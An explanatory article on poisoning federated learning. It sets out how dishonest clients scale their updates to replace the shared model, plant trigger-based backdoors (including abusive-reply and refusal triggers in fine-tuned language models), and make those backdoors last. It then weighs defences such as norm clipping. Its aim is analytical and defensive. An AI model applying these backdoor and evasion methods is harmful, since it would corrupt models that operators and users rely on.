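# Poisoning federated learning through manipulated client updates, and why those updates are hard to monitor

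## How federated learning works and where a false update enters

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records and send a central computer only the changes that training made to the copy. The central computer merges these changes into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the name at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They wanted models to learn from what people type and photograph on their phones without copying any of it to a data centre. They called the participants clients, the central computer the server, and what a client sends back an update, and the field still uses these terms.

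This arrangement limits how much personal data leaves the client, but the server's operator has to trust that each client produced its update correctly. A client can send an update designed to damage or manipulate the shared model, which security researchers call poisoning.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

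1. The server picks a set of clients. With phones, it may consider only those that are charging, idle and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The chosen clients download the current model and a program for training it.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data and computes an update.
4. The server collects the updates and averages them.
5. The server applies the average to the shared model, and the next round begins.

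By their estimate, a model for phones needs 500 to 10,000 rounds, spread over one to ten days.

Most of the computation happens in step 3. The client starts from the shared model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It takes a small batch of its own examples and computes a gradient, a list of numbers that indicate how each parameter should change to reduce the error on that batch. It adjusts every parameter slightly in that direction, then takes the next batch. In one of McMahan and colleagues' experiments, on recognising handwritten digits, each client held 600 images and went through them all five times in batches of ten, so it took 300 small steps before reporting anything.

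Training locally for many steps between rounds reduced the number of rounds needed. When the researchers distributed the images randomly among clients, the model reached 99% accuracy after 20 rounds, compared with 626 when each client computed a single gradient per round. When most clients held only two of the ten digits, it took 229 rounds instead of 483. The update in such a system is the net change over all 300 steps and doesn't record the individual steps.

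To write the server's part as a formula, let w be the shared model's parameters at the start of the round. Client k trains its copy until the parameters are wₖ, and its update is the difference Δₖ = wₖ − w. The server then computes the next shared model, w′:

**w′ = w + η · Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ**

Here Σₖ means a sum over the clients chosen for the round. Client k used nₖ training examples, and n is the total across the chosen clients, so the weights nₖ / n add up to one. The server's learning rate, η, scales how far the model moves. With η = 1, the new model is the weighted average of the clients' models, which is how McMahan and colleagues wrote it, under the name federated averaging. Their printed pseudocode sums over all clients, including those not chosen for the round, so the weights here are adjusted to cover only the chosen ones. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) still describes the method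 in the same terms.

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, write the rule with updates instead of whole models, which makes attacks easier to think about because the update is the part a client controls. They call any formula for combining updates an aggregation rule, and the average is the most common one. If each client takes one step, its update is its gradient times a fixed negative number, so averaging updates is equivalent to averaging gradients.

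Averaging the parameters of separate neural networks can produce a bad model, as McMahan and colleagues found when they averaged two digit recognisers that had started from different random parameters. When the two started from the same parameters and trained on different images, the average had a lower error on the full training set than either of them. This is why every chosen client receives the same model in step 2.

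Suppose the model has one parameter, and five honest clients with equal amounts of data send the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0. Each has a weight of one fifth, so the average is 5.0 / 5 = 1.0. With η = 1, the server moves the parameter from 3.0 to 4.0. Even honest updates differ slightly because the clients' data differ. A real update has an entry for every parameter, and the server averages each position separately in the same way.

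A false update enters between steps 3 and 4. The server supplies the training program, but the client's machine runs it, and the server averages whatever numbers it receives. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that users control the data and labels on their device as well as the content of the update. In the plain version of the method, the server cannot even check nₖ, which sets the client's weight, against the data.

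### Many devices or a few organisations

Federated learning comes in two main forms. Cross-device training uses very large numbers of phones or other personal devices, and cross-silo training joins a few organisations. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) notes that a cross-silo federation can have as few as two members, while cross-device ones can go well beyond millions. Avent and colleagues and Khan and colleagues give typical figures:

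| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Up to 10 billion | 2 to 100 |
| Clients in one round | 50 to 5,000 | All of them |
| How often one client takes part | Probably once per training task | Every round |
| Availability | Only a fraction at any time, and 5% or more drop out mid-round | Almost always available |

Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, is a cross-device case. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, report that every Gboard language model in production that learned from user data did so by federated learning with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. Google has since introduced a new production system, described by Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, in which phones no longer compute gradients. Instead, they upload encrypted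 data for training inside trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of server hardware that can prove which program they are running. An attacker could still upload false text from a phone, but would have no gradient to falsify. Google still calls this federated learning because its newer definition is based on privacy principles rather than on how the work is divided between machines. The five steps and the formula above describe the older arrangement, in which clients do the training.

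*TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025) gives a brain-tumour model as an example of cross-silo training. The disease varies so much, and laboratories prepare and stain tissue so differently, that no single site held enough data to train on. Federated learning let the institutions train on their combined data without moving it all to one place.

In a cross-silo federation of five equal hospitals, each hospital supplies a fifth of the average in every round. In a cross-device federation, a phone chosen along with 999 others supplies about a thousandth of the average and may never take part again. Avent and colleagues therefore judge that an attacker with one client may be insignificant in the cross-device setting but could have an enormous impact in the cross-silo one.

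### Kinds of poisoning

An attacker can tamper with the training data or with the update itself. In data poisoning, the client corrupts its training data and then trains as instructed. The simplest method is label flipping, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes as giving training examples incorrect labels. A hospital might label its tumour scans as healthy, run the prescribed program unaltered, and send the resulting update.

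In model poisoning, the client alters the update itself. In the toy case, a client whose training produced 1.0 could send a different number. A client could also send a number without training at all.

Model poisoning gives the attacker more freedom than data poisoning. A client that controls its updates can send any update that poisoned data would produce, along with many that no training run would produce. Khan and colleagues therefore treat an attacker limited to poisoning data as much weaker, and Avent and colleagues note that any defence against arbitrary updates can also be used against poisoned data. But data poisoning requires less access. Someone who can influence what a device records can poison its data without being able to change its software.

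Attackers also have different aims. An untargeted attack makes the model worse on all inputs, as when a keyboard's suggestions turn to nonsense. NIST classifies this as an availability attack because it stops people from using the model. A backdoor leaves the model working normally except on inputs the attacker has chosen. Avent and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels green cars as birds. In one version, the attacker has to add a small visual mark to the picture to trigger the mistake, while in another the model gets every green car wrong without a mark. Avent and colleagues use "targeted" and "backdoor" interchangeably, but NIST keeps "backdoor" for attacks with a trigger such as the mark. An attacker can pursue either aim through the data or through the update.

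Khan and colleagues rank backdoors as much weaker than untargeted attacks because they affect only some inputs. That ranking is fair if harm is measured by lost accuracy, but it is a poor guide to which attack an operator will miss. NIST observes that untargeted attacks usually show up in standard performance scores because they lower those scores substantially. A backdoored model that fails only on green cars can still have a good overall score.

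### What the server can see

The server has the model it sent out and the program it asked the clients to run. In an ordinary system, each client sends back either a gradient or a weight difference, meaning the change in the model's parameters (*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, 2025). Either one is a vector, a list with one number for each of the model's parameters. A next-word model that McMahan and colleagues trained in 2016, tiny by current standards, had 4,950,544 parameters, so a full update to it was a list of that many numbers.

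The server does not see the text or images behind a client's update. It also cannot observe the training, so receiving an update does not show that any training took place. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, not the individual ones.

This rules out checks that are routine when a developer holds all the training data in one place, such as comparing sources and looking for inconsistencies between records. The European Union's guide warns that federated learning prevents such comparisons across sources and makes it hard to judge whether a source is credible. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) calls this problem "federation opacity" and argues that it makes these systems particularly vulnerable to poisoning.

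Federated learning also makes the attacker's job easier. Someone who slips bad images into an ordinary dataset may have to make them look correctly labelled, in case a person checks. Goldblum and colleagues observe that a federated attacker can skip this, because the victim never sees the data. Google also trains Gboard models on synthetic text written by a language model. By contrast, developers can inspect this text before using it, which Xu and Zhang list as one of its advantages.

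The server can measure and compare the lists it receives and test the resulting model. Avent and colleagues describe a normal release process in which engineers evaluate a finished model on standard datasets or on clients held back for testing, then roll it out in stages so that they can withdraw it if it behaves badly. These tests should catch a model that has become worse in general, but they will catch a backdoor only if somebody happens to try an input that triggers it.

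An update is non-semantic, meaning that a person cannot understand it by reading it directly, because its numbers have an effect only in combination with the model they change. A moderator reviewing a photograph or a message, by contrast, sees what its audience would see and can judge it on that basis.

### Four views and four questions

Researchers disagree about how dangerous poisoning is and how to defend against it. Some think a few dishonest clients, or even one, can take over the shared model, while others think the danger is small at production scale. Some proposed defenses use statistics to filter out bad updates on the server. Others have the server test how the model behaves or require clients to prove that they did the assigned work.

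Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions:

- Can a person, or another model, read what an update does?
- Can statistics tell an attack from honest variation, such as the spread from 0.9 to 1.1 in the toy case?
- How many clients can an attacker control?
- Can updates be both private and open to inspection?

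## The view that a few dishonest clients can take over the model

The most pessimistic view of poisoning starts from the fact that the server averages the clients' updates. In the toy example, the four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which add up to 4.0. If the fifth sends −20 instead of 1.0, the average becomes (4.0 − 20) / 5 = −3.2. The server then moves the parameter from 3.0 to −0.2, when honest training would have moved it to 4.0.

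The dishonest client can also set the average to any target T by sending 5T − 4.0, because (4.0 + 5T − 4.0) / 5 = T. For T = 2, it sends 6. This requires knowing that the other updates add up to 4.0, which a client normally can't see, but a rough guess works nearly as well. If the client guesses 4.5, the average misses T by only 0.1, because the server divides the error of 0.5 by five.

### Why reweighting the average does not help

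A server might hope to fix this by giving some clients more weight than others. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no choice of fixed weights works. They were studying Byzantine failures, a term from distributed computing for machines that behave in completely arbitrary ways. Their result covers every aggregation rule of this form:

**F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ**

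Here Vᵢ is the update from client i, λᵢ is its weight, which can be any number except zero, and n is the number of clients. Let U be any list of numbers of the right length. Client n can make the server compute U by sending

**Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ**

When the server multiplies this by λₙ and adds the other terms, those terms cancel and leave U. The toy attack uses the same formula with every weight equal to one fifth.

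Recruiting more honest clients does not change the result. With a thousand equal clients, the attacker multiplies its update by 1,000 instead of five. Giving the attacker a weight of zero would stop the attack, but the server would have to know which client to exclude. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) also concludes that if the server averages the clients' models, an attacker who controls one device can set the shared parameters to anything.

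Blanchard and colleagues assume an attacker who sees every other update. That is generous to the attacker, though the toy case suggests that one who has to guess the other updates does almost as well. A more important limitation is that the proof assumes the server accepts numbers of any size. It does not cover a server that caps the length of each update, because such a server no longer uses fixed weights.

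### Model replacement

An attacker who sends −20 will probably ruin the model, and operators tend to notice a ruined model. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, used the same arithmetic to swap in a model that still works but contains a backdoor. They call this model replacement. They write the server's step as

**G′ = G + (η / n) · Σᵢ (Lᵢ − G)**

G is the current shared model, G′ is the next one, and Lᵢ is client i's model after local training, so client i's update is Lᵢ − G. The sum is over the m clients in the round. Here n is the number of clients in the whole federation, not the number of training examples, and the server's learning rate η is on a different scale from before. When η = n / m, G′ is the plain average of the m clients' models.

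The attacker first trains a model X that it would like everyone to have. It starts from G and trains on a mixture of ordinary examples and backdoored ones, so X does the main task about as well as G. If the attacker sent X − G as its update, the server would shrink it by η / n and little of the backdoor would survive. So the attacker multiplies it by n / η first and sends

**(n / η) · (X − G)**

The two factors cancel when the server aggregates, which gives

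**G′ = X + (η / n) · Σ (Lᵢ − G), summed over the honest clients**

The next shared model is therefore X plus whatever the honest clients contributed in that round, and the smaller that contribution, the closer the model is to X. Early in training, honest clients are learning the same patterns, so their updates reinforce each other and can overwrite the backdoor. Near convergence, when the model has almost stopped improving, their updates mostly reflect quirks of their own data and largely cancel out.

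In the toy case, suppose the attacker wants to move the parameter from 3.0 to 5.0. There are five clients, so it sends 5 × 2.0 = 10. If the honest updates still add up to 4.0, the parameter becomes 3.0 + 14 / 5 = 5.8. If training has nearly finished and they add up to 0.1, it becomes 5.02.

The attacker does not need the exact factor either. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction experiments, a factor below n / η did not fully replace the model, but the backdoor still worked most of the time.

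### One client in one round

Their image experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They divided the photographs unevenly among 100 clients, and the server picked ten at random in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a vertically striped wall. The attacker controlled one client, which took part in one round.

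The attack success rate, which the early papers call backdoor accuracy, is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. This rate rose to almost 100% immediately after that round and then declined gradually. Accuracy on the main task did not fall. When the attacker only poisoned its data and sent the resulting update unscaled, a single round did not introduce the backdoor at all.

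The near-100% figure comes from a narrow test. Only the attacker's training data included cars with the chosen feature, and the researchers measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three photographs they had held back. This shows that the backdoor reached the shared model, but not how reliably it would work on green cars in general.

The word-prediction experiment was closer to a phone keyboard. Each of 83,293 Reddit users acted as one client, and the server chose 100 per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a particular phrase with a particular word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", or "search online using" with "Bing". Again, the attacker needed only one client in one round. When the researchers planted ten such backdoors at once, all ten worked at least 90% of the time right after the attack, and accuracy on ordinary text fell by less than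 1%.

They then varied the share of clients under the attacker's control and averaged the success rate over 100 rounds:

| | Model replacement | Data poisoning with a similar effect |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1% of clients | 20% of clients |
| Word prediction, 50% attack success | 0.01% of clients | 2.5% of clients |

For word prediction, 0.01% of the 83,293 clients is about eight. The server should pick one of them about once in 100 rounds, so the attack works only if a single appearance is enough. The paper is inconsistent about how many data-poisoning clients it compares them with. Its introduction says 400, but 2.5% would be about 2,000. On either figure, control over the update made each dishonest client as effective as dozens of clients that could only poison data.

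### The same attack from the first rounds

In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) gave the attacker a single client and let it attack from the start of training. The main task was to recognise clothing in Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 small greyscale training images. In the ten-client setting, every client took part in every round. The attacker wanted the model to classify one image of a sandal as a sneaker.

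The attacker's client trained toward that mistake and multiplied the result by ten to offset its one-tenth weight. The shared model assigned the wrong label a probability of 0.63 after the second round, 0.93 after the third and 0.99 after the fourth. When the attacker also used the previous round to estimate what the other clients would send, the probabilities were 0.82, 0.98 and 1.0. The model still went on to perform well on the validation images. The researchers got similar results with a different kind of network trained on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

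They also tried data poisoning by adding 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal to the attacker's training set, but it failed completely. About 50 poisoned examples can be enough when one developer trains a model on a single dataset. The difference comes from averaging, which shrinks the poisoned client's contribution to a tenth while the other nine clients' updates pull the model back toward the right answer.

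Bhagoji and colleagues say that model replacement does not work before the model has converged, and they scale up only the part of the update that serves the attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reply that this makes the model forget the attack quickly, so the attacker has to take part in every round. Both criticisms are consistent with the algebra, since the leftover honest term is large early in training and anything planted then has to survive many more rounds of honest updates. A hospital that takes part in every round can therefore use either method, while a phone that takes part only once would need to use model replacement late in training.

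These experiments have limits. Bhagoji and colleagues' main results concern a single image, and the simple version of their attack was easy to catch because the attacker's model, tested on its own, was much less accurate than the shared one. They then built versions that look more like honest updates. One client in ten is a far larger share than an attacker could expect to control among millions of phones, and other researchers object that such settings are unrealistic for production systems. However, a single compromised hospital in a consortium of ten would make up that share.

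### Backdoors on rare inputs

So far, honest clients' training has worked against the attacker's. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) looked for backdoors that honest training would mostly leave intact. They chose inputs, called edge cases, that almost never occur in the honest clients' data. Formally, a set of examples is edge-case if each input's probability under the normal data distribution is above zero but at most some small number p.

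A client computes its gradient only from its own examples. If no honest client has a photograph of a Southwest Airlines plane, no honest gradient pushes the model to label such planes correctly. Honest training can still erase the backdoor, but only if it changes the same parameters for other reasons.

Wang and colleagues also give a geometric argument. Take one layer of the network and let D be the change that the attacker makes to its weights. An ordinary input reaches the layer as a list of numbers a, and the attacker wants the layer's output for it to stay the same, so Da = 0. A backdoor input reaches the layer as b, and the attacker wants the output to change by c, so Db = c. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives D(b − a) = c, and therefore

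**‖D‖ ≥ ‖c‖ / ‖b − a‖**

where the double bars stand for size. If the backdoor input looks almost the same to the layer as some ordinary input, ‖b − a‖ is close to zero and the attacker has to change the weights a great deal. If it looks unlike anything ordinary, a small change may be enough.

They also prove that a suitable small change exists for networks that can be fooled by slightly altered inputs. The proof assumes that the lists of numbers for all the examples are linearly independent, which is impossible when there are more examples than the layer has inputs. Real training sets are usually larger than that, so although the theorem explains why rare inputs are easier targets, it doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed against a particular model.

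Wang and colleagues experimented on five tasks, with between 200 and 80,000 clients. In one, the attacker labelled Southwest planes as trucks. In another, it labelled handwritten sevens from Swedish church records as ones. The other three used photographs of people in traditional dress, tweets about the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos, and sentences about Athens. They report that the backdoors took hold as long as 0.5% to 1% of clients were dishonest. Even plain data poisoning could work, although it had failed against the more ordinary targets in the 2018 experiments.

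The researchers then gave honest clients some of the rare examples, correctly labelled. The attack weakened in all five tasks as the honest clients' share grew, which supports the explanation. It was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of the rare examples.

A backdoor of this kind affects few people, but they may all belong to the same small group, such as people with an uncommon style of handwriting. An attacker who can get a rare phrase into the model's inputs can reach more people by using that phrase as the trigger.

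### How long a backdoor lasts

A model can lose a backdoor as it continues training with honest clients. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a single parameter. The attacker sets the parameter to the value the backdoor needs and then stops participating. In each later round, honest clients' updates may move it away from that value, so the chance that the backdoor survives keeps falling.

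They measure a backdoor's lifespan by how many rounds its success rate stays above 50% after the attacker leaves. In a next-word model trained on Reddit posts, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50% after 11 rounds and reached zero after 24. Their own attack, which mainly changes the parameters that honest clients change least, stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. The server capped the length of every update throughout.

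In a larger simulation with 100 clients per round, the attacker sent only 150 of the 300,000 updates, or one in 2,000. The ordinary backdoor lasted 56 rounds and the more durable one lasted 154.

The trigger also affects how long a backdoor lasts. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that models forgot backdoors sooner when the trigger was a common phrase, presumably because such phrases also occur in honest clients' text. Even a weak backdoor, which completed "like driving" with "Jeep", worked more than 20 rounds after a single attack. Backdoors they planted near convergence lasted much longer than those planted in the first rounds, as the algebra implies.

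A phone model trains for hundreds or thousands of rounds, so a backdoor that lasts 67 rounds would reach users in the finished model only if the attacker inserted it near the end of training. This constrains an attacker who cannot choose when the server picks their client, though less so if the operator keeps training the model after release.

Newer attacks last longer. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), dishonest clients took part in the first 400 rounds of training on CIFAR-10 and then left. The server was running FLAME, a defence that filters updates, caps their length and adds noise. The new attack's success rate stayed high during the honest training that followed, while that of Zhang and colleagues' method gradually declined.

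*STAIN-FL* (2026), which studies surveillance systems, reports a more mixed pattern. Backdoor success rates above 40% fell quickly once the attack ended, but lower rates persisted for hundreds of rounds. The most persistent backdoor never settled below 20% in the 919 rounds after the attack. A surveillance system that still fails on a fifth of the attacker's chosen inputs is a problem for its operator, even if the backdoor's lifespan has ended by Zhang and colleagues' definition.

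### Federated fine-tuning of language models

Researchers have since turned to large language models. Organisations that cannot pool their documents can fine-tune a shared model together, and each usually sends a LoRA adapter instead of a full update. An adapter is a compact change to the model's weights, stored as the product of two small matrices. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses an adapter with 16,777,216 numbers for LLaMA2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta with about 6.7 billion parameters. If the server averages adapters entry by entry, the arithmetic of the toy case applies unchanged.

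Chen and colleagues ran a federation of ten clients, all of which took part in every round. Up to four were dishonest. Those clients poisoned half of their training data and multiplied their updates by 1.2. The researchers tried five kinds of trigger, including the made-up word "BadMagic" and the phrase "Discussing OpenAI". In one set of experiments the trigger was meant to produce abusive replies to harmless requests, and in another it was meant to make the model refuse them. These are the attack success rates under plain averaging, with the range across the five kinds of trigger:

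| Model | Abusive replies, with trigger | Abusive replies, without | Refusals, with trigger | Refusals, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 44–92% | 0–3% | 40–91% | 0–1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18–52% | 1–15% | 36–85% | 0–1% |
| Mistral-7B | 7–38% | 0% | 21–41% | 0–4% |

The gap between the columns with and without a trigger is what a backdoor should produce. In a third set of experiments, meant to make the models answer dangerous questions, the trigger made little difference. LLaMA complied with 43% to 57% of requests with the trigger and 40% to 47% without it. The fine-tuning had weakened the model's safeguards in general, which is a different harm from a backdoor.

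A bigger problem with reading these results as a hidden takeover is that the averaged model was very bad at its ordinary job. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was about 256,000, compared with 353 for the model produced by the researchers' own defence. Nobody would deploy a model that bad, so a backdoor in it would not stay hidden for long. Four dishonest clients out of ten is also more than "a few".

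Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested a single attacker in a system with no server. Sixteen participants exchanged adapters with their neighbours in a network, and each averaged the adapters it received with its own. One participant, the attacker, trained its adapter to refuse any request that contained a trigger word.

For the first twelve rounds, honest participants' refusal rate barely differed from the rate in a run without an attacker, but then it climbed steeply. By the last round, the worst-affected honest participant refused 78% of requests containing the trigger, compared with 5% when there was no attacker. Across four combinations of model and dataset, the average refusal rate among the attacker's direct neighbours ranged from 48% to 63%. No honest participant had trained on a poisoned example. They acquired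 the backdoor through averaging and then passed it on to their own neighbours. The attacker had more influence than its one-in-sixteen share suggests, because each participant averages only over its neighbourhood.

*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) reports backdoor attacks that worked without any dishonest clients. The researchers fine-tuned two open models, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, for 100 rounds with ten clients that followed the rules. Some of the training data was poisoned, as it might be if the clients had downloaded it from a public source. When 10% of the examples were poisoned, and these were spread across all the clients, the attack success rate was between 93% and nearly 100%, even when the trigger was as ordinary as the word "Firstly". When 2% were poisoned, it was still above 70%.

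The success rate fell below 1% when the poisoned data reached only one client in ten, and rose above 60% when it reached four in ten. Averaging therefore protected the language model from one client that had bad data and reported its training honestly. This matches the failed data-poisoning attempts of 2018 and shows how much the pessimistic view depends on the attacker's freedom to alter the update. Chen and colleagues' attackers used little of that freedom. They scaled their updates by a factor of 1.2, while a single client out of ten would need a factor of ten to replace the model.

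## The view that poisoning is a small danger at production scale

An attacker who controls one client in ten can do a lot of damage, but in a system with a billion phones that would mean hijacking 100 million of them. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that assumptions like this have made poisoning look far more dangerous than it is. Two of the four authors worked at Google, whose keyboard is one of their main examples. The paper concludes that production systems with many devices resist poisoning well even under plain averaging, and that the only extra protection they need is a limit on the length of each update, which takes little computation.

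The paper's own numbers only weakly support the claim about plain averaging. The case for the limit is much stronger, at least against attacks that try to make the whole model worse. The experiments did not include backdoors.

### Which attackers are realistic

Shejwalkar and colleagues sort attackers by their access to devices, their knowledge of the model, and whether they poison once or repeatedly. They consider only two of the eight combinations practical. One is a data poisoner who never sees the model being trained and poisons the data once, before training starts. The other is a model poisoner who sees the current model whenever the server picks one of the hijacked devices, and can write a new false update each time.

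Proponents of this view estimate that an attacker could in practice control at most about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, because breaking into phones and keeping control of them is expensive. Earlier papers on untargeted attacks typically assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of 50 to 100 clients, all of which took part in every round. The lower limits come from surveys and discussions among specialists, so they are expert judgements, not counts of hijacked phones. They also assume that the operator already keeps out fake accounts.

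Researchers still often test attacks under the older assumptions. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 attacks with 17 defences in a simulation where every client took part in every round. A different *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) examined 19 studies of coordinated backdoor attacks and found that many did not report how many attackers the server picked per round.

Lian and colleagues measured how much the number of attackers matters in a distributed backdoor attack, in which several dishonest clients each train on one piece of a trigger, such as part of a small pattern in an image. Earlier papers had credited the attack's success to splitting the trigger, but they had compared several attackers with a single one. In 875 training runs, Lian and colleagues also tested the same number of attackers all using the complete trigger. Adding attackers raised the attack success rate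 by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Splitting the trigger among the same number of attackers changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when the researchers tuned both versions equally. This supports Shejwalkar and colleagues' complaint that researchers can make an attack look clever simply by giving it more clients.

### Plain averaging under attack

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested their two attackers on CIFAR10, on FEMNIST, which contains handwritten letters and digits, and on Purchase, which contains shopping records. The server picked 50 clients per round for FEMNIST and 25 for the other two.

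The data poisoner gave its clients a large number of mislabelled examples. The model poisoner trained its copy to increase the error instead of reducing it, then multiplied the resulting update by an enormous number. These are the accuracies that the paper's introduction gives for plain averaging:

| Dataset | Total clients | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
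|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The model still learns, which contradicts the older claim that a single dishonest client can prevent it from learning at all. It learns mainly because the server picks so few clients each round that most rounds include no attacker.

But 0.01% of 34,000 is only three or four clients, and a ten-point loss from so few is not small, even by the paper's own standard. The paper justifies studying untargeted attacks on the grounds that a fall from 85% to somewhere between 78% and 82% would matter commercially. It adds that an operator might never notice such a fall, because nobody would know that 85% had been possible. NIST's observation that untargeted attacks show up in performance scores therefore applies better to large losses than to moderate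 ones.

The figures are also uncertain. The paper's results section puts the FEMNIST loss from model poisoning at about two points, not ten, and the loss from data poisoning at about five points, not two. The CIFAR10 result is for 0.01% of 1,000 clients, which is a tenth of a client, so it cannot describe a fixed group of hijacked devices.

Their measure of damage is also a problem, because it compares the highest accuracy the model reached during training with and without the attack. They report that under plain averaging, selecting even one model poisoner stops the model from learning further. A model could therefore reach 73%, be ruined in the next round, and still count as having lost only ten points. Comparing peak accuracy is reasonable for an operator who saves every version and can identify the best one, but it is a poor measure of damage to the final model.

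### Norm clipping

The cheap limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend is called norm clipping or norm bounding. The server measures the length of each update and shrinks any that exceed a fixed limit M:

**clip(Δₖ) = Δₖ / max(1, ‖Δₖ‖ / M)**

The length ‖Δₖ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in the update. If the length is no greater than the limit M, the server divides by one, which leaves the update unchanged. If it is greater, the server shrinks every number by the same factor, so that the length becomes M and the direction stays the same. For example, a limit of 2 turns the update (3, 4), which has length 5, into (1.2, 1.6). The server then averages the clipped updates as usual.

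In the toy case, a clipping limit of 2 leaves the four honest updates unchanged and reduces the attacker's −20 to −2. The average update becomes (4.0 − 2) / 5 = 0.4, and the parameter moves from 3.0 to 3.4. Without clipping, the parameter would have dropped to −0.2, and with five honest clients it would have reached 4.0. One attacker can still slow training but can no longer reverse it. With two dishonest clients out of five, the average update would be about (3.0 − 4) / 5 = −0.2, so the model would move backwards.

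Clipping therefore makes the attacker's influence depend on its share of clients again, so the proof by Blanchard and colleagues that one client can set the average to anything no longer applies. In a round of 1,000 clients whose honest updates are all about 1.0, one attacker who sends −2 lowers the average by only 0.003.

Clipping also takes little computation, since measuring the updates' lengths takes about as much as averaging them. Some other defences compare every update with every other, which is hard to do when a round has thousands of clients. Clipping also need not make the model worse. With no attacker, Shejwalkar and colleagues got 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR10 both with and without clipping.

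With clipping or either of two more elaborate defences, the attacks reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point when the attacker's share was within the practical limits. Even when the attacker controlled 1% of clients, the reduction was below one point in most settings. That 1% is a hundred times the paper's estimate of a realistic share for model poisoning, which leaves a good margin for error in the estimate. When the attacker controlled 10% of clients, some attacks succeeded despite clipping.

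They also ran a longer test, with an attacker who controlled 0.1% of clients and kept poisoning for 5,000 rounds. Accuracy fell by less than five points with clipping and did not fall with the more elaborate defences. A phone model may train for up to 10,000 rounds, so this test is more relevant than the shorter runs of 500 or 1,000. The effects of small malicious updates may have added up under clipping, but they came nowhere near giving the attacker control of the model.

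For data poisoning, they suggest the even simpler defence of limiting how many examples each client may train on. Their most damaging data poisoners used tens of thousands of mislabelled examples, while an honest client had about 20 to 50. With more realistic amounts, the damage was negligible under every defence they tested. The official training program can enforce the limit on data poisoners because they run that program, but model poisoners can ignore it.

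### Clipping against backdoors

Shejwalkar and colleagues' results are all for untargeted attacks, so the claim that backdoors are also a small danger needs separate evidence. In an appendix, they acknowledge that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor even against state-of-the-art defences, although the same method has no effect as an untargeted attack.

Some of the evidence comes from *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), another paper with authors from Google. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people and picked 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read sevens written by 30 particular people as ones. Unlike in earlier experiments, honest clients could have correctly labelled examples of the same sevens.

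Without a defence, the attack was much less effective when the attacker controlled under 1% of clients. To test clipping, Sun and colleagues put one attacker in every round, equivalent to 3.3% of all clients, and assumed the attacker knew the limit on update length. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy.

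Limiting the length of updates works because model replacement requires the attacker to enlarge its update to cancel the averaging. With 30 clients in a round, the attacker has to multiply its update by about 30. If the result cannot be longer than 3, the attacker's own model can differ from the shared one by a length of only 0.1, which is often too small a change to hold a backdoor. A limit of 5 allowed a difference of 0.17, and the backdoor survived, though it weakened when the server also added a little random noise to every parameter.

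Clipping followed by noise is also the standard method for differential privacy, but Sun and colleagues added much less noise than privacy requires. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had less success with the same combination in 2018. Settings strict enough to stop their backdoor also made the model much worse at its main task. With looser settings, the backdoor worked if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the clients in a single round.

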